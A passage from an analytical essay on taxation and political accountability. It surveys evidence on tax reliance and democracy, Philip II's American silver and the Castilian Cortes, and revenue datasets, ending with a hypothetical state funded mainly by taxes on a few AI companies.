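Timing also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Prichard and colleagues note that a government may grant elections first, hoping to collect more tax afterwards, or that taxpayers may withhold payment until the government makes concessions, so tax revenue falls just before democracy advances. Under a standard model in which taxes rise first, both cases would count as evidence against the fiscal contract, although both are bargains of the kind it describes. A sudden fall in tax revenue can therefore be a sign of citizens' strength.

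Experiments avoid some of these problems because they assign the tax at random. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighborhoods, where 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work.

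This is good evidence that taxing people can make them more politically active, even in a poor country with a weak state. Only about one owner in nine paid, so the collector's visit may have mattered as much as the payment. The experiment measured what citizens did, and a government can hold well-attended meetings without changing anything in response. It therefore supports the part of the fiscal contract in which taxpayers make demands, but not the part in which rulers meet them.

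### Lasting autocracies and failing democracies

An average effect on democracy scores could come from autocracies that survive longer, from democracies that collapse, or from both. Prichard and colleagues separately estimated the yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy and that a democracy would become an autocracy. The table applies to a developing country with no civil war and otherwise average characteristics. The ten-year figures follow from the yearly ones if nothing else changes.

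| Tax reliance | Autocracy becomes democratic within a year | Within ten years | Democracy becomes autocratic within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 29% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 19% | 1.9% | 18% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 11% | 7.4% | 53% |

The estimates for autocracies are clearer when they use non-tax revenue. An autocracy that receives 2 percent of GDP in non-tax revenue has a 4.2 percent chance of becoming democratic in a year. At 10 percent of GDP the chance is 1.6 percent, and at 20 percent it is 0.4 percent. Over ten years, the chance is roughly one in three for an autocracy at 2 percent of GDP and one in 23 for an autocracy at 20 percent.

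The table's figures for democracies are more alarming than the evidence justifies. Only 16 changes from democracy to autocracy occurred in the period, compared with 46 in the other direction, and hardly any democracies had a tax reliance near 20 percent. The margin of error for the 7.4 percent figure runs from zero to almost 19 percent a year.

Non-tax revenue on its own had no significant effect on the survival of democracies after one year. After five years it seemed to endanger them, but that result disappeared in comparisons of each country only with itself over time. Changing the dividing line between democracy and autocracy also sometimes reversed the effect. Low reliance on taxes was a more consistent warning sign, which suggests that a democracy is at greatest risk when large income from rents coincides with very weak tax collection. But weak tax collection may be a symptom of a weak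 state, and democracy fails in weak states for many reasons.

Kevin Morrison, by contrast, found in 2009 that non-tax revenue stabilizes whatever type of government receives it, democratic or not. In a dictatorship, the main threat comes from poor citizens who want more from the state, and extra money can pay for schools, clinics and benefits that keep them quiet. In a democracy, the threat comes from wealthy people who resent high taxes and might support a coup, and extra money lets the government tax them less. Morrison's measure included foreign aid, and Prichard and colleagues doubt the quality of the aid figures and the wisdom of combining them with oil revenue.

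The two studies agree that rents help autocrats stay in power, but disagree about whether rents harm democracies, protect them or make little difference. On Morrison's account, a democracy can be stable without being accountable. A democracy that lives on rents might keep holding elections for decades while the people who once paid for the government gradually lose influence over what it does.

### Norway and the order of events

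Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports were worth 13.5 percent of GDP in 1995, compared with 15 percent in Syria and 12 percent in Iran in 1983. But all adult Norwegians had been able to vote since 1913, and the country found its first large oilfield only in 1969. By then it had established parties, independent courts, strong unions and a tax administration that reached every household. When the money came, voters could already decide through parliament how to use it. They put much of it into a public fund, and the government went on taxing wages and consumption.

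In most of the Gulf, ruling families received oil revenue before anyone had built an elected body strong enough to claim it, so later demands for a share of power had to overcome a government that was already rich. On this view, rents tend to preserve the distribution of power that exists when they arrive. Botswana fits this pattern. It had an elected government at independence in 1966 and discovered its largest diamond deposits the following year. In 1995 its mineral exports equaled 35 percent of GDP, the highest share in Ross's data, and it was still a democracy.

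Norway was also rich, at peace and well governed before 1969, so its experience cannot show that the order of events protected it. Ross's model does not settle the matter either. It predicts that an oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if income were $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. The predictions differ because the oilfield would make up about 38 percent of the poorer country's economy and 6 percent of the richer one's. The model assumes that each percentage point of GDP from oil does the same harm everywhere, so the difference is not evidence that richer countries resist the effect.

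The pattern also has exceptions. Venezuela was already a major oil producer when it became a democracy in 1958, and it remained democratic for about four decades before becoming an autocracy.

### What a falling tax share would indicate

Suppose tax reliance in a democracy fell from 90 to 60 percent because the government had found another source of income. The system GMM estimate implies that its democracy score, out of 100, would be about 5 points lower after a year and 36 points lower in the long run. The mean group estimate implies a long-run fall of 6 points. If the country resembled the developing countries in the sample, its chance of becoming an autocracy within ten years would rise from 7 to 18 percent, though its democracy would still probably survive.

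It is uncertain how long a change in revenue takes to affect democracy. Prichard and colleagues generally found larger effects after three or five years than after one, and Andersen and Ross found effects only after three to five years, but Ross's tax effect disappeared within about three. If the longer delays are right, a change in revenue would give observers a few years' warning before the democracy score changed. The warning would be longest in a country like Norway, where strong institutions might delay any effect for decades, but a slow effect would also be hardest to distinguish from no effect there.

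In an autocracy, the same fall in tax reliance would most likely prevent a transition to democracy that would otherwise have happened, so it would probably produce no visible event. An observer could detect this effect only by comparing the country with similar autocracies that still relied on taxes and seeing how many of them had held free elections in the meantime.

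## Did American silver free the Spanish Crown from the Cortes?

Modern statistics on oil and democracy cover only a few decades for most countries, but Castile, the largest of the kingdoms that made up Spain, has a much longer record. In the 1540s Spanish colonists found some of the world's richest silver mines, and the king took a share of their output. By the 1660s Castile's parliament, the Cortes, had stopped meeting except for ceremonies. Several economic historians think the silver helped cause this, and the Crown's surviving accounts are detailed enough to check whether the timing fits their argument.

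### What the cities controlled

In the sixteenth century, 18 cities had votes in the Cortes. According to Drelichman in *European State Finance (1348 to 1700)*, it met every three years on average, often for a year or two at a time, so it was almost always in session. Refusing to renew existing taxes would have counted as rebellion, but the Cortes could refuse or delay the king's requests for higher taxes, or ask for something in return.

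The most valuable tax was the alcabala, a sales tax that brought in about a third of royal income. The legal rate was 10 percent, but the Crown had too few officials to collect it. From 1537 the cities paid the king a fixed sum each year and raised the money however they liked. This agreement, the encabezamiento, kept the real rate at about 2 to 3 percent in the early 1570s. The king therefore needed the cities to approve a larger sum and to collect it.

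The Cortes also had some control over borrowing. The Crown's long-term bonds, called juros, paid interest out of a particular tax, and the king could issue them only against revenue that the Cortes had classed as "ordinary." Ordinary revenue made up 55 percent of the total between 1555 and 1596. The king could also take short-term loans, called asientos, from foreign bankers without approval.

The king also did not need approval to spend silver. Minerals belonged to the Crown, which took up to a fifth of what private miners produced. In Peru, the Spanish authorities drafted Indigenous people to work the mines (Abad and Palma 2021, *The Fruits of El Dorado*). Few Castilians helped produce the silver, so few could have stopped production by refusing to work. In that respect, the silver resembled an oil state's external rent, although it came from the king's own colonies rather than foreign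 customers.

### Silver's share of revenue

Álvarez Nogal and Serrano Hernández (2022), in *Recursos y transferencia de dinero en el Imperio español*, calculate silver's share of the Crown's income in Castile for each five-year period from 1555. Their higher figures include silver that the king seized from private owners.

| Period | Crown's own silver | With seized silver | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
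| 1555–59 | 15% | 38% | Philip II becomes king; first default |
| 1560–64 | 13% | 13% | Second default; cities agree to pay more |
| 1565–69 | 15% | 18% | Dutch revolt begins |
| 1570–74 | 13% | 13% | Philip asks the cities to pay three times as much |
| 1575–79 | 16% | 17% | Third default; payment doubles |
| 1580–84 | 21% | 21% | Philip becomes king of Portugal |
| 1585–89 | 24% | 24% | Defeat of the Armada |
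| 1590–94 | 11% | 11% | Cortes approves a new tax, the millones |
| 1595–99 | 27% | 28% | Fourth default |

Over Philip's reign, from 1556 to 1598, silver supplied about 20 percent of revenue. The alcabala and the servicios (direct taxes voted by the Cortes) together supplied 35 percent. Drelichman puts taxes collected through the Church at 13 to 18 percent and customs at about 10 percent. That leaves roughly a fifth for royal monopolies, sales of land, offices and titles, and many smaller sources.

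These figures are modest by the standards of oil states. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, find a peak of 29 percent in 1587–89, compared with 24 percent for oil and gas in Norway and 82 percent in Saudi Arabia in the early 2000s. Castile approached the conventional 40 percent threshold for an allocation state only in the late 1550s, because the king was seizing merchants' silver as it reached Seville and giving them bonds in return. These seizures were forced loans from people in his own kingdom, so the higher figure is poor evidence that he could do without them.

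### How the Crown borrowed against silver

Drelichman and Voth accept that silver was never enough to replace taxes. They argue that it mattered because of what the Crown could borrow. Bankers would lend heavily to a king who had a large income that no assembly could cut off. In 1589, for example, the Genoese banker Agustín Spínola agreed to provide a million ducats in Spain, mostly in monthly installments, and Philip gave him permission to send two ships to America and collect repayment there. (The fleet's commander refused to hand over the silver, and the Crown repaid Spínola's brother in Seville.)

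The king could spend such loans on a war without asking the cities. When his debts became too large to service, he suspended payments and asked the Cortes for higher taxes. By then his army was fighting without pay, and he could lose the war if the Cortes refused. Wealthy families in the cities also held royal debt, so they probably preferred a tax rise to a long default. Once the Cortes gave in, the king could issue new bonds backed by the extra taxes, settle with his bankers and start borrowing again. Abad and Palma compare this to American presidents who send troops abroad and then dare Congress to stop paying for them.

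Philip did something like this in the 1570s. War against the Dutch rebels was consuming his revenue, and in 1573 he asked the Cortes to triple the encabezamiento. When it refused, he threatened to cancel the agreement and collect the full 10 percent himself. The cities knew he did not have the staff to do it and kept refusing. In 1575 he stopped payment on 14.6 million ducats of short-term loans, about two years' revenue. Unpaid Spanish soldiers then sacked Antwerp, a loyal city, and the revolt spread.

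According to Drelichman and Voth, the Cortes gave way after the sack of Antwerp, doubling the annual payment in return for few concessions and no control over spending. Drelichman's survey places the compromise earlier, as default approached, which would mean that the cities gave in to the threat of bankruptcy rather than to the disaster in Flanders. In 1577 a record shipment of silver helped Philip settle with his bankers, who gave up 38 percent of what he owed them and were lending again by 1578.

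Drelichman and Voth doubt that, without silver, anyone would have lent Philip enough to do the same against taxes he hoped to extract later. Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue without collateral, and neither did Philip's father, Charles V, before American silver began to arrive in large amounts.

But silver alone cannot explain how much Philip borrowed. A steady income can pay the interest on a debt of this size:

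Debt = annual income ÷ interest rate

Philip defaulted on 14.6 million ducats of debt. If that was two years' revenue, the Crown received about 7.3 million a year. Silver made up 13 percent of revenue in the early 1570s, or about 0.95 million. The Crown promised an average return of 19.7 percent on short-term loans, so silver could have paid the interest on about 4.8 million ducats, a third of the defaulted debt. The bankers must have expected taxes to cover much of the rest.

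Many of those taxes came from the cities. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, in *Debt policy under constraints*, explain that each town paid bondholders their interest out of its encabezamiento and sent the king only what remained. Investors trusted the bonds because local officials, not the king, controlled these payments. These long-term bonds made up more than 80 percent of Castile's debt, and the king needed to issue more of them to refinance his short-term loans. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley therefore argue that crises came because interest on the bonds had used up the taxes behind them, not because cash was short.

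Drelichman and Voth, in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, argue instead that his finances were sound in the long run and that he defaulted because he ran short of cash. The 1575 crisis partly supports both views. Silver shipments had been poor for three years, but the recovery depended on the doubled encabezamiento as well as the 1577 fleet. Most likely, silver affected how long Philip could fight before he had to ask the cities for money, while the cities' taxes limited how much he could eventually owe.

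Borrowing also made the king dependent on his lenders. A group of Genoese families provided over 70 percent of his short-term loans and negotiated together after a default. He could not repay his favorites and default on the others, because they would all stop lending.

### Did the cities lose power when silver arrived?

The Crown won its most important victory over the cities a generation before the great American silver mines opened. In 1520 Charles V asked the Cortes to pay for his journey to Germany to take up the title of Holy Roman Emperor. He moved the session to remote La Coruña and won the vote through bribery and pressure. A mob in Segovia lynched one of the city's delegates on his return, and thirteen cities joined the revolt of the Comuneros. Great lords who had stayed out turned against the rebels when the movement became hostile to the aristocracy. In April 1521 royal cavalry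 and artillery crushed the rebel army at Villalar.

American treasure played a small part even then. The revolt prevented the Crown from collecting the new tax, so Charles paid for his fleet with gold taken from the Aztecs. But the gold did not decide the battle, and the mines at Potosí, in modern Bolivia, were not discovered until 1545. The Cortes's long resistance in the 1570s suggests that it could still refuse the king after the defeat of the Comuneros. Drelichman (2003), in *All that Glitters*, instead took the defeat to mean that the Cortes would from then on approve almost anything the king wanted, in which case it had little power left to lose when the silver arrived.

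The negotiations of 1588–90 are harder to reconcile with the idea that silver freed the Crown from the Cortes. The failed Armada against England had cost about 10 million ducats, roughly a year's revenue, and Philip asked the Cortes for 8 million more over six years. Silver was near its highest share of revenue, yet his ministers had to work hard to get the money. *The Vote of the Millones (1590)* (1987) cites letters in which they discuss stopping delegates from conferring with one another or writing home without permission. The ministers also suggested that a count write to his son, an official in Toledo, to win him over. In one city, officials arrested six voting members of the council in a single morning.

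The Cortes approved the money in April 1590, but Granada, Segovia and Soria refused to take part. Philip also wanted to extend the encabezamiento for 20 years, but by November 1589 only five cities were willing, and he accepted six years.

The cities attached conditions to the new tax, an excise known as the millones, and set up a commission to see that the Crown kept them. Drelichman calls this the first time a representative assembly in a large European state had some control over spending. The assembly lost that control because the king filled the commission with his own supporters. Drelichman's survey says this took less than a decade, while his chapter with Voth says it began in the 1620s. In 1647 the Crown's finance council absorbed the commission.

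The Cortes won its greatest formal concession when silver was plentiful and lost it over a period when silver was declining. This is the opposite of what we would expect from silver's share of revenue alone. It fits Drelichman and Voth's argument better, because Philip had already spent borrowed money on the Armada and the cities feared an English attack. But large silver revenues did not stop the cities from bargaining when the king needed more than silver could pay for.

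### How silver changed the economy

Silver could also have reduced the cities' influence by damaging their trade. Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022), in *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, estimate its economic effects by comparing Spain with a "synthetic" Spain, an average of England, France, Sweden and northern and central Italy, weighted to closely match Spain in the fifteenth century. They attribute the difference between the two after 1500 to silver. The other countries also received American silver, but later and through trade, so the comparison measures only the effect of getting it first.

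By the mid-seventeenth century, Spanish prices were up to three times as high as in the synthetic Spain, but this gap had disappeared by 1750. Spanish income per head was on average 12 percent higher than in the synthetic Spain between 1550 and 1600, and close to 40 percent higher around 1600. It then fell behind, and by 1750 it was 40 percent lower.

The fall in income is less certain than the rise in prices. England makes up 73 percent of the synthetic Spain used for income per head, and English incomes began to grow steadily in the mid-seventeenth century, so some of the gap in 1750 reflects England's success. Charotti and colleagues find a similar pattern when they leave out any one country, but the results are more volatile. Their method also cannot separate the effects of silver from those of other things that happened mainly to Spain after 1500, such as inheriting a European empire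 and fighting to keep it.

Higher prices made Spanish goods harder to sell abroad. Over about half a century, wool exports through the port of Santander fell from 17,000 sacks a year to 605 by 1622. The population of Burgos, one of the cities in the Cortes, fell from 20,000 in 1575 to 3,000 in 1646. In 1588, however, the city's royal governor told the king that unsafe seas and the long war in Flanders had ruined its trade. Silver helped pay for that war, so it may have contributed to the city's decline under either explanation. Whatever the cause, Burgos had lost most of its people and so had much less tax to offer the king or withhold from him.

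### Was Spain ever absolutist?

Drelichman and Voth think the habits of government that silver encouraged lasted after the silver declined in the early seventeenth century, which would explain why the Cortes did not recover its power. Irigoin and Grafe (2006), in *Bargaining for Absolutism*, question whether the Crown had ever escaped its need to bargain. By their account, the Crown depended increasingly on the Cortes to approve taxes towards the mid-seventeenth century. When the Cortes stopped meeting in the 1660s, the king negotiated directly with each city over renewing the millones.

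They describe a monarchy that had to bargain with almost everyone. Each territory kept its own laws and taxes, and the Crown had almost no control over collection. Officials who disliked an order could declare that they would "obey but not comply," meaning they accepted the king's authority but would wait to carry out the order until he was better informed. In the 1620s and 1630s Philip IV's chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, tried to spread taxes more evenly across the king's territories. He failed, and the Crown responded by giving local authorities more power.

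Grafe later argued that a weak, divided state and fragmented markets held back Spain's economy. Charotti and colleagues reply that Spain's markets were no more fragmented than was usual at the time, and that the state could raise about as much revenue as most others in western Europe. They do not claim that Spain had always been absolutist. Abad and Palma also note that the Cortes met about as often as England's parliament until the second half of the seventeenth century. They conclude that Spain's institutions deteriorated after 1500 and blame silver for much of it.

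Counting meetings of the Cortes is a weak test of power, since a king who is short of money has to call his parliament often. Irigoin and Grafe are more convincing on absolutism, because a ruler who leaves tax collection to the cities cannot ignore them. But the disappearance of the Cortes still mattered, because cities that negotiated one at a time could protect their own interests but had no shared assembly in which to challenge a war or set conditions on spending. Once the Cortes stopped meeting, the Crown no longer needed to keep delegates apart, as Philip II's ministers had tried to do in 1588.

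### What would an observer have seen in 1560?

Anyone with perfect accounts in 1560 would probably have concluded that the king needed his cities more than ever. His own silver supplied only about 15 percent of revenue, and the large seizures of private silver had just ended. Interest had taken almost all of his ordinary revenue since the start of his reign. He had defaulted in 1557 and was defaulting again, and short-term lending did not fully resume until 1566. When he returned from Flanders, he called the Cortes and negotiated a 37 percent increase in the encabezamiento, which took effect in 1562.

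The share of revenue from ordinary taxes would also have been misleading, because a rise would have looked like growing dependence on taxpayers' consent. Álvarez Nogal and Serrano Hernández show that ordinary revenue doubled from 1.6 million ducats in 1556 to 3.2 million in 1570. Philip negotiated only the alcabala increase. He imposed most of the new charges on his own authority, including a duty on wool exports, customs posts on the Portuguese border and a salt monopoly. He still depended on taxpayers' trade, and ordinary revenue stopped growing when the Dutch revolt disrupted wool exports and cloth imports.

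The best early evidence was the growth in royal revenue collected in America, which was seven times as high in 1580 as in 1560, and 14 times as high by 1591. An observer who knew about Potosí and the new method of refining silver with mercury might have expected some of this increase, but its size would have been hard to predict. The treasury classed silver as "extraordinary" income because nobody knew how much would arrive each year.

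Borrowing was an earlier signal than silver's share of revenue. Between 1566, when Genoese lending was under way, and the default of 1575, Philip built up short-term debts worth two years' revenue, while silver's share hardly changed. It passed 20 percent only in the early 1580s, after the cities had agreed to double their payment.

Total debt would still have exaggerated the king's freedom, because so much of it rested on taxes the cities controlled. A better measure would have been how long he could fund a war without a vote in the Cortes. Most short-term loan contracts named the income the Crown would use to repay them, so an observer could have added up the loans to be repaid from silver and compared the total with the yearly cost of the army in Flanders.

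## Which datasets show where states get their money?

To calculate tax reliance, a researcher needs a government's total revenue, its taxes, and the part of those taxes that comes from oil, gas or minerals. Most governments publish the first two, but far fewer publish the third. No worldwide dataset reported resource revenue on a standard basis until 2014, as Knebelmann notes in *Natural resources' impact on government revenues* (2017).

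### The main datasets

The Government Revenue Dataset (GRD) is the best starting point for most countries. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), a research center in Britain, launched it in 2014, and UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute in Helsinki, has hosted it since 2016. According to ICTD's *Government Revenue Dataset* page, the latest release, from November 2025, covers 196 countries. The dataset divides revenue into taxes, non-tax revenue, grants, and social contributions, which workers and employers pay into public insurance schemes such as pensions.

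The GRD's compilers take most of their figures from the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and choose between them country by country. McNabb, Oppel and Chachu (2021), in *Government Revenue Dataset (2021)*, explain that they follow no fixed ranking, but favor sources that identify resource revenue and include regional and local governments. In India, for example, figures for the central government alone would omit the almost half of taxes that the states collect. In a companion note, Oppel, McNabb and Chachu (2021) report that the 2021 version had total revenue for about 75 percent of combinations of country and year. Iraq and South Sudan, which both depend on oil, were among the countries with large gaps.

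The IMF's Government Finance Statistics classify revenue in detail for many countries but do not identify revenue from natural resources. The IMF also publishes a database of long-run trends, which Sawadogo, Rimal and colleagues (2026) extended to 195 countries and to 2024. In the IMF's *World Revenue Longitudinal Database (WoRLD)* (2026), taxes have supplied between 55 and 60 percent of government revenue since the early 2000s. This share is a poor guide to how much governments depend on working people, because the IMF counts social security contributions as non-tax revenue.

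For rich countries, the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) has the longest and most detailed tax series, starting in 1965. It covers taxes and social contributions but no other revenue, so it cannot show what share of total revenue comes from taxes. The GRD's compilers calculate non-tax revenue for these countries by subtracting taxes from the total revenue in each country's national accounts. Separate OECD editions for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific do include non-tax revenue. The OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026) reports non-tax revenue ranging from 1.1 percent of GDP in Sri Lanka to 171.9 percent in Tokelau, a Pacific territory whose grants and property income are larger than its economy.

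Two other datasets cover earlier years. The Global State Revenues and Expenditures dataset, which Viola Lucas and Thomas Richter built from historical IMF documents, records governments' oil and gas income from 1946 to 2006. Haber and Menaldo assembled their fiscal reliance series mainly from treasury reports and central bank bulletins. Their sources for Iran begin with a bank bulletin from 1934. A change of source can look like a change in revenue, so they used as few sources as possible for each country and checked that any two agreed where their years overlapped.

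| Dataset | Countries | Years | Latest release | What it records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Revenue Dataset | 196 | 1980–2023 | November 2025 | Taxes, non-tax revenue, grants and social contributions, with resource revenue separate where possible | Missing years, including in some oil states |
| IMF Government Finance Statistics | Many | Varies by country | Updated yearly | The same four categories in more detail | No resource revenue |
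| OECD Revenue Statistics, member countries | 38 | 1965–2024 | December 2025 | Taxes and social contributions | No non-tax revenue |
| Global State Revenues and Expenditures | Worldwide | 1946–2006 | 2016 | Revenue and spending, with oil and gas income separate | Nothing after 2006 |
| Haber and Menaldo | 18 | Independence (or 1800) to 2006 | 2010 | Resource revenue as a share of the total | Few countries; Saudi Arabia is missing |

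### Separating oil taxes from other taxes

Earlier datasets mixed resource and non-resource taxes because international rules classify a payment by its legal form. Two governments might each collect 60 from oil companies and 40 in taxes from everyone else. The first charges the companies a royalty on each barrel, which counts as property income, a type of non-tax revenue. The second taxes their profits, which counts as corporate tax. In the IMF's Government Finance Statistics, taxes would make up 40 percent of the first government's revenue and 100 percent of the second's, though both depend equally on oil.

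The GRD corrects this with a subtraction:

Non-resource taxes = all taxes − taxes on natural resources

Both governments now have a tax reliance of 40 percent. The GRD also divides corporate tax, indirect taxes and non-tax revenue into resource and non-resource parts. For this, its compilers often use the reports IMF staff write after their regular consultations with each government. These reports tend to have less detail on ordinary taxes, but they often show how much a government received from oil.

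The separation is still imperfect. UNU-WIDER (2023) warns that relatively few countries report their total resource revenue. Some identify resource taxes but not resource royalties, or the reverse. Where resource revenue is below about 1 percent of GDP, there are usually no separate figures, so the GRD treats all of it as ordinary tax. Knebelmann adds that IMF reports do not define resource revenue consistently. They differ on whether it includes income from refining and the sales taxes that oil companies pay.

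A missing figure for royalties does not affect tax reliance, because royalties are not in the numerator and total revenue already includes them. When the figure for resource taxes is missing, however, tax paid by an oil company looks like tax paid by the public. The GRD puts a caution flag on observations where this problem is significant. Anyone downloading the data from another website should check how that site handles the flags. Our World in Data's *Tax revenue as share of GDP* (2026), for instance, removes observations whose overall quality is doubtful but keeps those with unseparated resource taxes.

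Social contributions can change the result even more. Suppose a country raises 25 percent of GDP in taxes, 15 percent in social contributions and 10 percent from other sources. Its tax reliance is 80 percent if contributions count as taxes, 71 percent if they are left out of both taxes and total revenue, and 50 percent if they count as non-tax revenue. UNU-WIDER advises most users to leave them out because many developing countries report them poorly. Where the data are good, it makes more sense to include them when measuring dependence on citizens, because they come out of the wages of people who could stop working.

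Measuring taxes against GDP instead of total revenue creates a different problem. If a new oilfield doubles a country's GDP from 100 to 200 and everyone else keeps paying 20 in tax, non-oil taxes fall from 20 to 10 percent of GDP although nobody is paying less. Knebelmann therefore measured non-oil taxes in dollars, and found no sign that oil revenue had displaced them in 31 oil producers. If the government took a share of the oil money, taxes would also fall as a share of total revenue, but that fall would correctly show that the government had another source of income.

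### What the accounts leave out

Even a perfect classification covers only the money that appears in the accounts. Kuwait's official budget leaves out the income of its sovereign wealth fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority, and some of the profits that the state oil company and the central bank hand over. The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates both. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, the budget had a deficit of 2.2 percent of GDP, but with the missing income added, the government had a surplus of 27.7 percent.

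The IMF puts the fund's assets at 640 percent of GDP, enough to pay for more than 12 years of government spending at the current rate. This estimate is uncertain because the fund does not publish its balance sheet, and the IMF says publishing it would require a constitutional amendment. No measure based on annual revenue captures this reserve. A ruler with such a fund could survive a long tax strike even if taxes had previously supplied most of his income.

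Other countries do include their fund's income. Mappr's *Mapped* (2026), which draws on IMF figures, puts Norway's government revenue at 59.5 percent of GDP and attributes part of it to the country's oil fund. Comparing Norway's official budget with Kuwait's would therefore count investment income only for Norway.

Many national oil companies pay little into the budget, and changes in who owns a state company's shares can also keep money out of it. In 2024 the Saudi government transferred another 8 percent of Aramco, the national oil company, to companies owned by its sovereign wealth fund. The dividends on those shares now go to those companies instead of the treasury, so the budget understates how much the Saudi state receives from oil. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, reports that oil's share of Saudi government revenue averaged 63 percent over a recent three-year period,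 compared with 88 percent in 2014. It attributes the fall to lower oil prices and to new taxes such as value-added tax. Only the new taxes would make the government more dependent on its residents.

Every revenue series excludes borrowing, because a loan creates a debt of equal size. But borrowing still lets a government spend without asking taxpayers, as Philip II did. If a government collects 100, of which 80 is tax, and borrows another 50, taxes are 80 percent of its revenue but only 53 percent of the money it has to spend. Kuwait passed a law in March 2025 that allowed it to issue debt for the first time since 2017. In 2025 it sold bonds worth 11.8 percent of GDP, about eight times what it collects annually in taxes, fees and social contributions.

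### Kuwait and Denmark

The GRD's latest figures are for 2023, so the following comparison uses newer ones from the same kinds of source. For Kuwait, the IMF report gives revenue in the 2024/25 fiscal year as a percentage of GDP:

| Source | % of GDP | In the official budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 39.6 | Yes |
| Taxes and fees | 1.2 | Yes |
| Social contributions | 0.2 | Yes |
| Other non-oil revenue | 4.1 | Yes |
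| Investment income | 26.5 | No |
| Profit transfers | 3.5 | No |
| **Total** | **75.2** | |

Tax reliance = 100 × (1.2 + 0.2) ÷ 75.2 ≈ 2%

This slightly overstates the true figure, because the IMF combines taxes with fees. Using only the official budget would raise it to 3 percent.

Denmark collected 45.2 percent of GDP in taxes and social contributions in 2024, the highest of the 36 countries with preliminary figures, according to the OECD (2025). Its total revenue is harder to establish because the OECD's tax series does not report it. The *OECD* table on HistorySaid, a website that republishes official statistics, lists Denmark's total revenue as 50.77 percent of GDP in 2025, 2 percent lower than the year before. That implies about 51.8 percent in 2024.

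Tax reliance = 100 × 45.2 ÷ 51.8 ≈ 87%

Using the Mappr figure for Denmark's total revenue, 49.1 percent of GDP, would raise this to 92 percent, but that figure is for 2026. The OECD's tax total also includes a small amount of tax on North Sea oil and gas, which a stricter calculation would subtract. None of these corrections would come close to closing the gap with Kuwait. They would matter much more for telling whether Denmark's tax reliance had fallen by three or four percentage points over a decade.

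Kuwait's fiscal reliance, the share of revenue from oil, is much more sensitive to definitions. It is 88 percent in the official budget and 53 percent when total revenue includes the fund's income and the profit transfers. It is 93 percent if these also count as oil money, on the grounds that oil paid for the fund's investments and most of the transfers come from the oil company. The IMF lists investment income separately in its detailed budget table but includes it under oil in its summary.

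Whether investment income counts as oil money will matter more as Kuwait's fund grows. The IMF projects that by 2031/32 Kuwait will receive almost as much from investments as from oil. If investment income is not counted as oil money, fiscal reliance will fall from 53 to 44 percent, and Kuwait will seem less dependent on rents. But taxes, fees and social contributions will still supply less than 3 percent of revenue. The government will depend less on oil buyers and more on foreign companies and borrowers, and will need its citizens' money hardly more than it does now.

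### Taxes from a few AI companies

In Kuwait, low tax reliance gives the right answer even when fiscal reliance is misleading. But both measures would mislead in a country like the one described earlier, which lives on its AI companies. In this invented example, the government collects 100 in revenue:

| Source | Amount | GRD category |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 30 | Taxes on individuals |
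| Taxes on consumption | 20 | Taxes on goods and services |
| Profit taxes on a few AI companies | 40 | Non-resource corporate tax |
| Fees and dividends | 10 | Non-tax revenue |

Tax reliance = 100 × (30 + 20 + 40) ÷ 100 = 90%

The country's tax reliance of 90 percent is about the same as Denmark's, although its government gets more from a handful of companies than from everyone's wages. If those companies produced oil, the GRD would subtract their payments, which are 40 percent of revenue, from taxes. Tax reliance would then be 50 percent, and fiscal reliance would rise from zero to 40 percent, the conventional threshold for an allocation state.

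The GRD would offer one clue, because it reports corporate tax separately and 40 percent of revenue would be an extraordinarily high share. But the same figure could come from 200,000 ordinary businesses that together employed most of the workforce, and a government that taxed them would still need people to go to work. Orbitax's *OECD Report Finds Corporate Tax Revenues Remain Elevated While Tax Rates Stabilise* (2026) describes corporate tax revenues in 2023 as historically high, but a national total cannot show whether a country is moving towards relying on businesses like these or on companies that employ few people.

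The simplest remedy would be to copy the GRD's treatment of oil by dividing corporate tax into AI and non-AI parts. Subtracting the AI part from taxes would lower tax reliance in the example from 90 to 50 percent. But it would be hard to decide which profits count as AI profits. Officials can usually identify an oil company's oil income because the company needs a license for a particular field. AI profits could appear in the accounts of a chip designer, a data center owner, a software company or a bank that has replaced most of its staff. Large technology companies also earn money from advertising and older software, and they could move profits between subsidiaries to avoid having them classified as AI profits.

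A record of which companies pay the most tax would avoid the need to define AI. Tax authorities already know how much each company pays. They could publish the share of total state revenue that comes from profit taxes on the ten largest payers, along with the number of people those companies employ in the country. The figure should exclude income tax withheld from staff and sales tax collected from customers. Otherwise a supermarket chain with 300,000 employees could be mistaken for a source of revenue that needs few people. For example, a share of 40 percent from companies with 1 percent of the country's jobs would be a clear warning, whatever the companies sold.

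Ireland's tax authority reports each year how much corporation tax the ten largest payers contribute. In recent years they have paid more than half of the total, and most of them are foreign multinationals. The country's total tax revenue alone does not show how much comes from these few companies.

Reporting on oil and mining revenue is more detailed and could be a model for AI. More than 50 countries belong to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which requires them to disclose what each oil, gas and mining company pays to the government. No equivalent exists for AI companies. European Union rules now require multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million to publish their profits, taxes and number of employees in each member state. Researchers should be able to use these reports to calculate how much tax a large AI company pays per employee in, say, Ireland or Germany,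 but the reports combine most countries outside the EU into a single figure.

No statistical body appears to have proposed a separate category for government revenue from AI companies. The closest official step is in the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, which provides for AI as a separate item within computer software. Countries that adopt it could show how much their companies invest in AI, but they would still record the tax on the resulting profits as ordinary corporate tax.

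## What does labor's share of income reveal?

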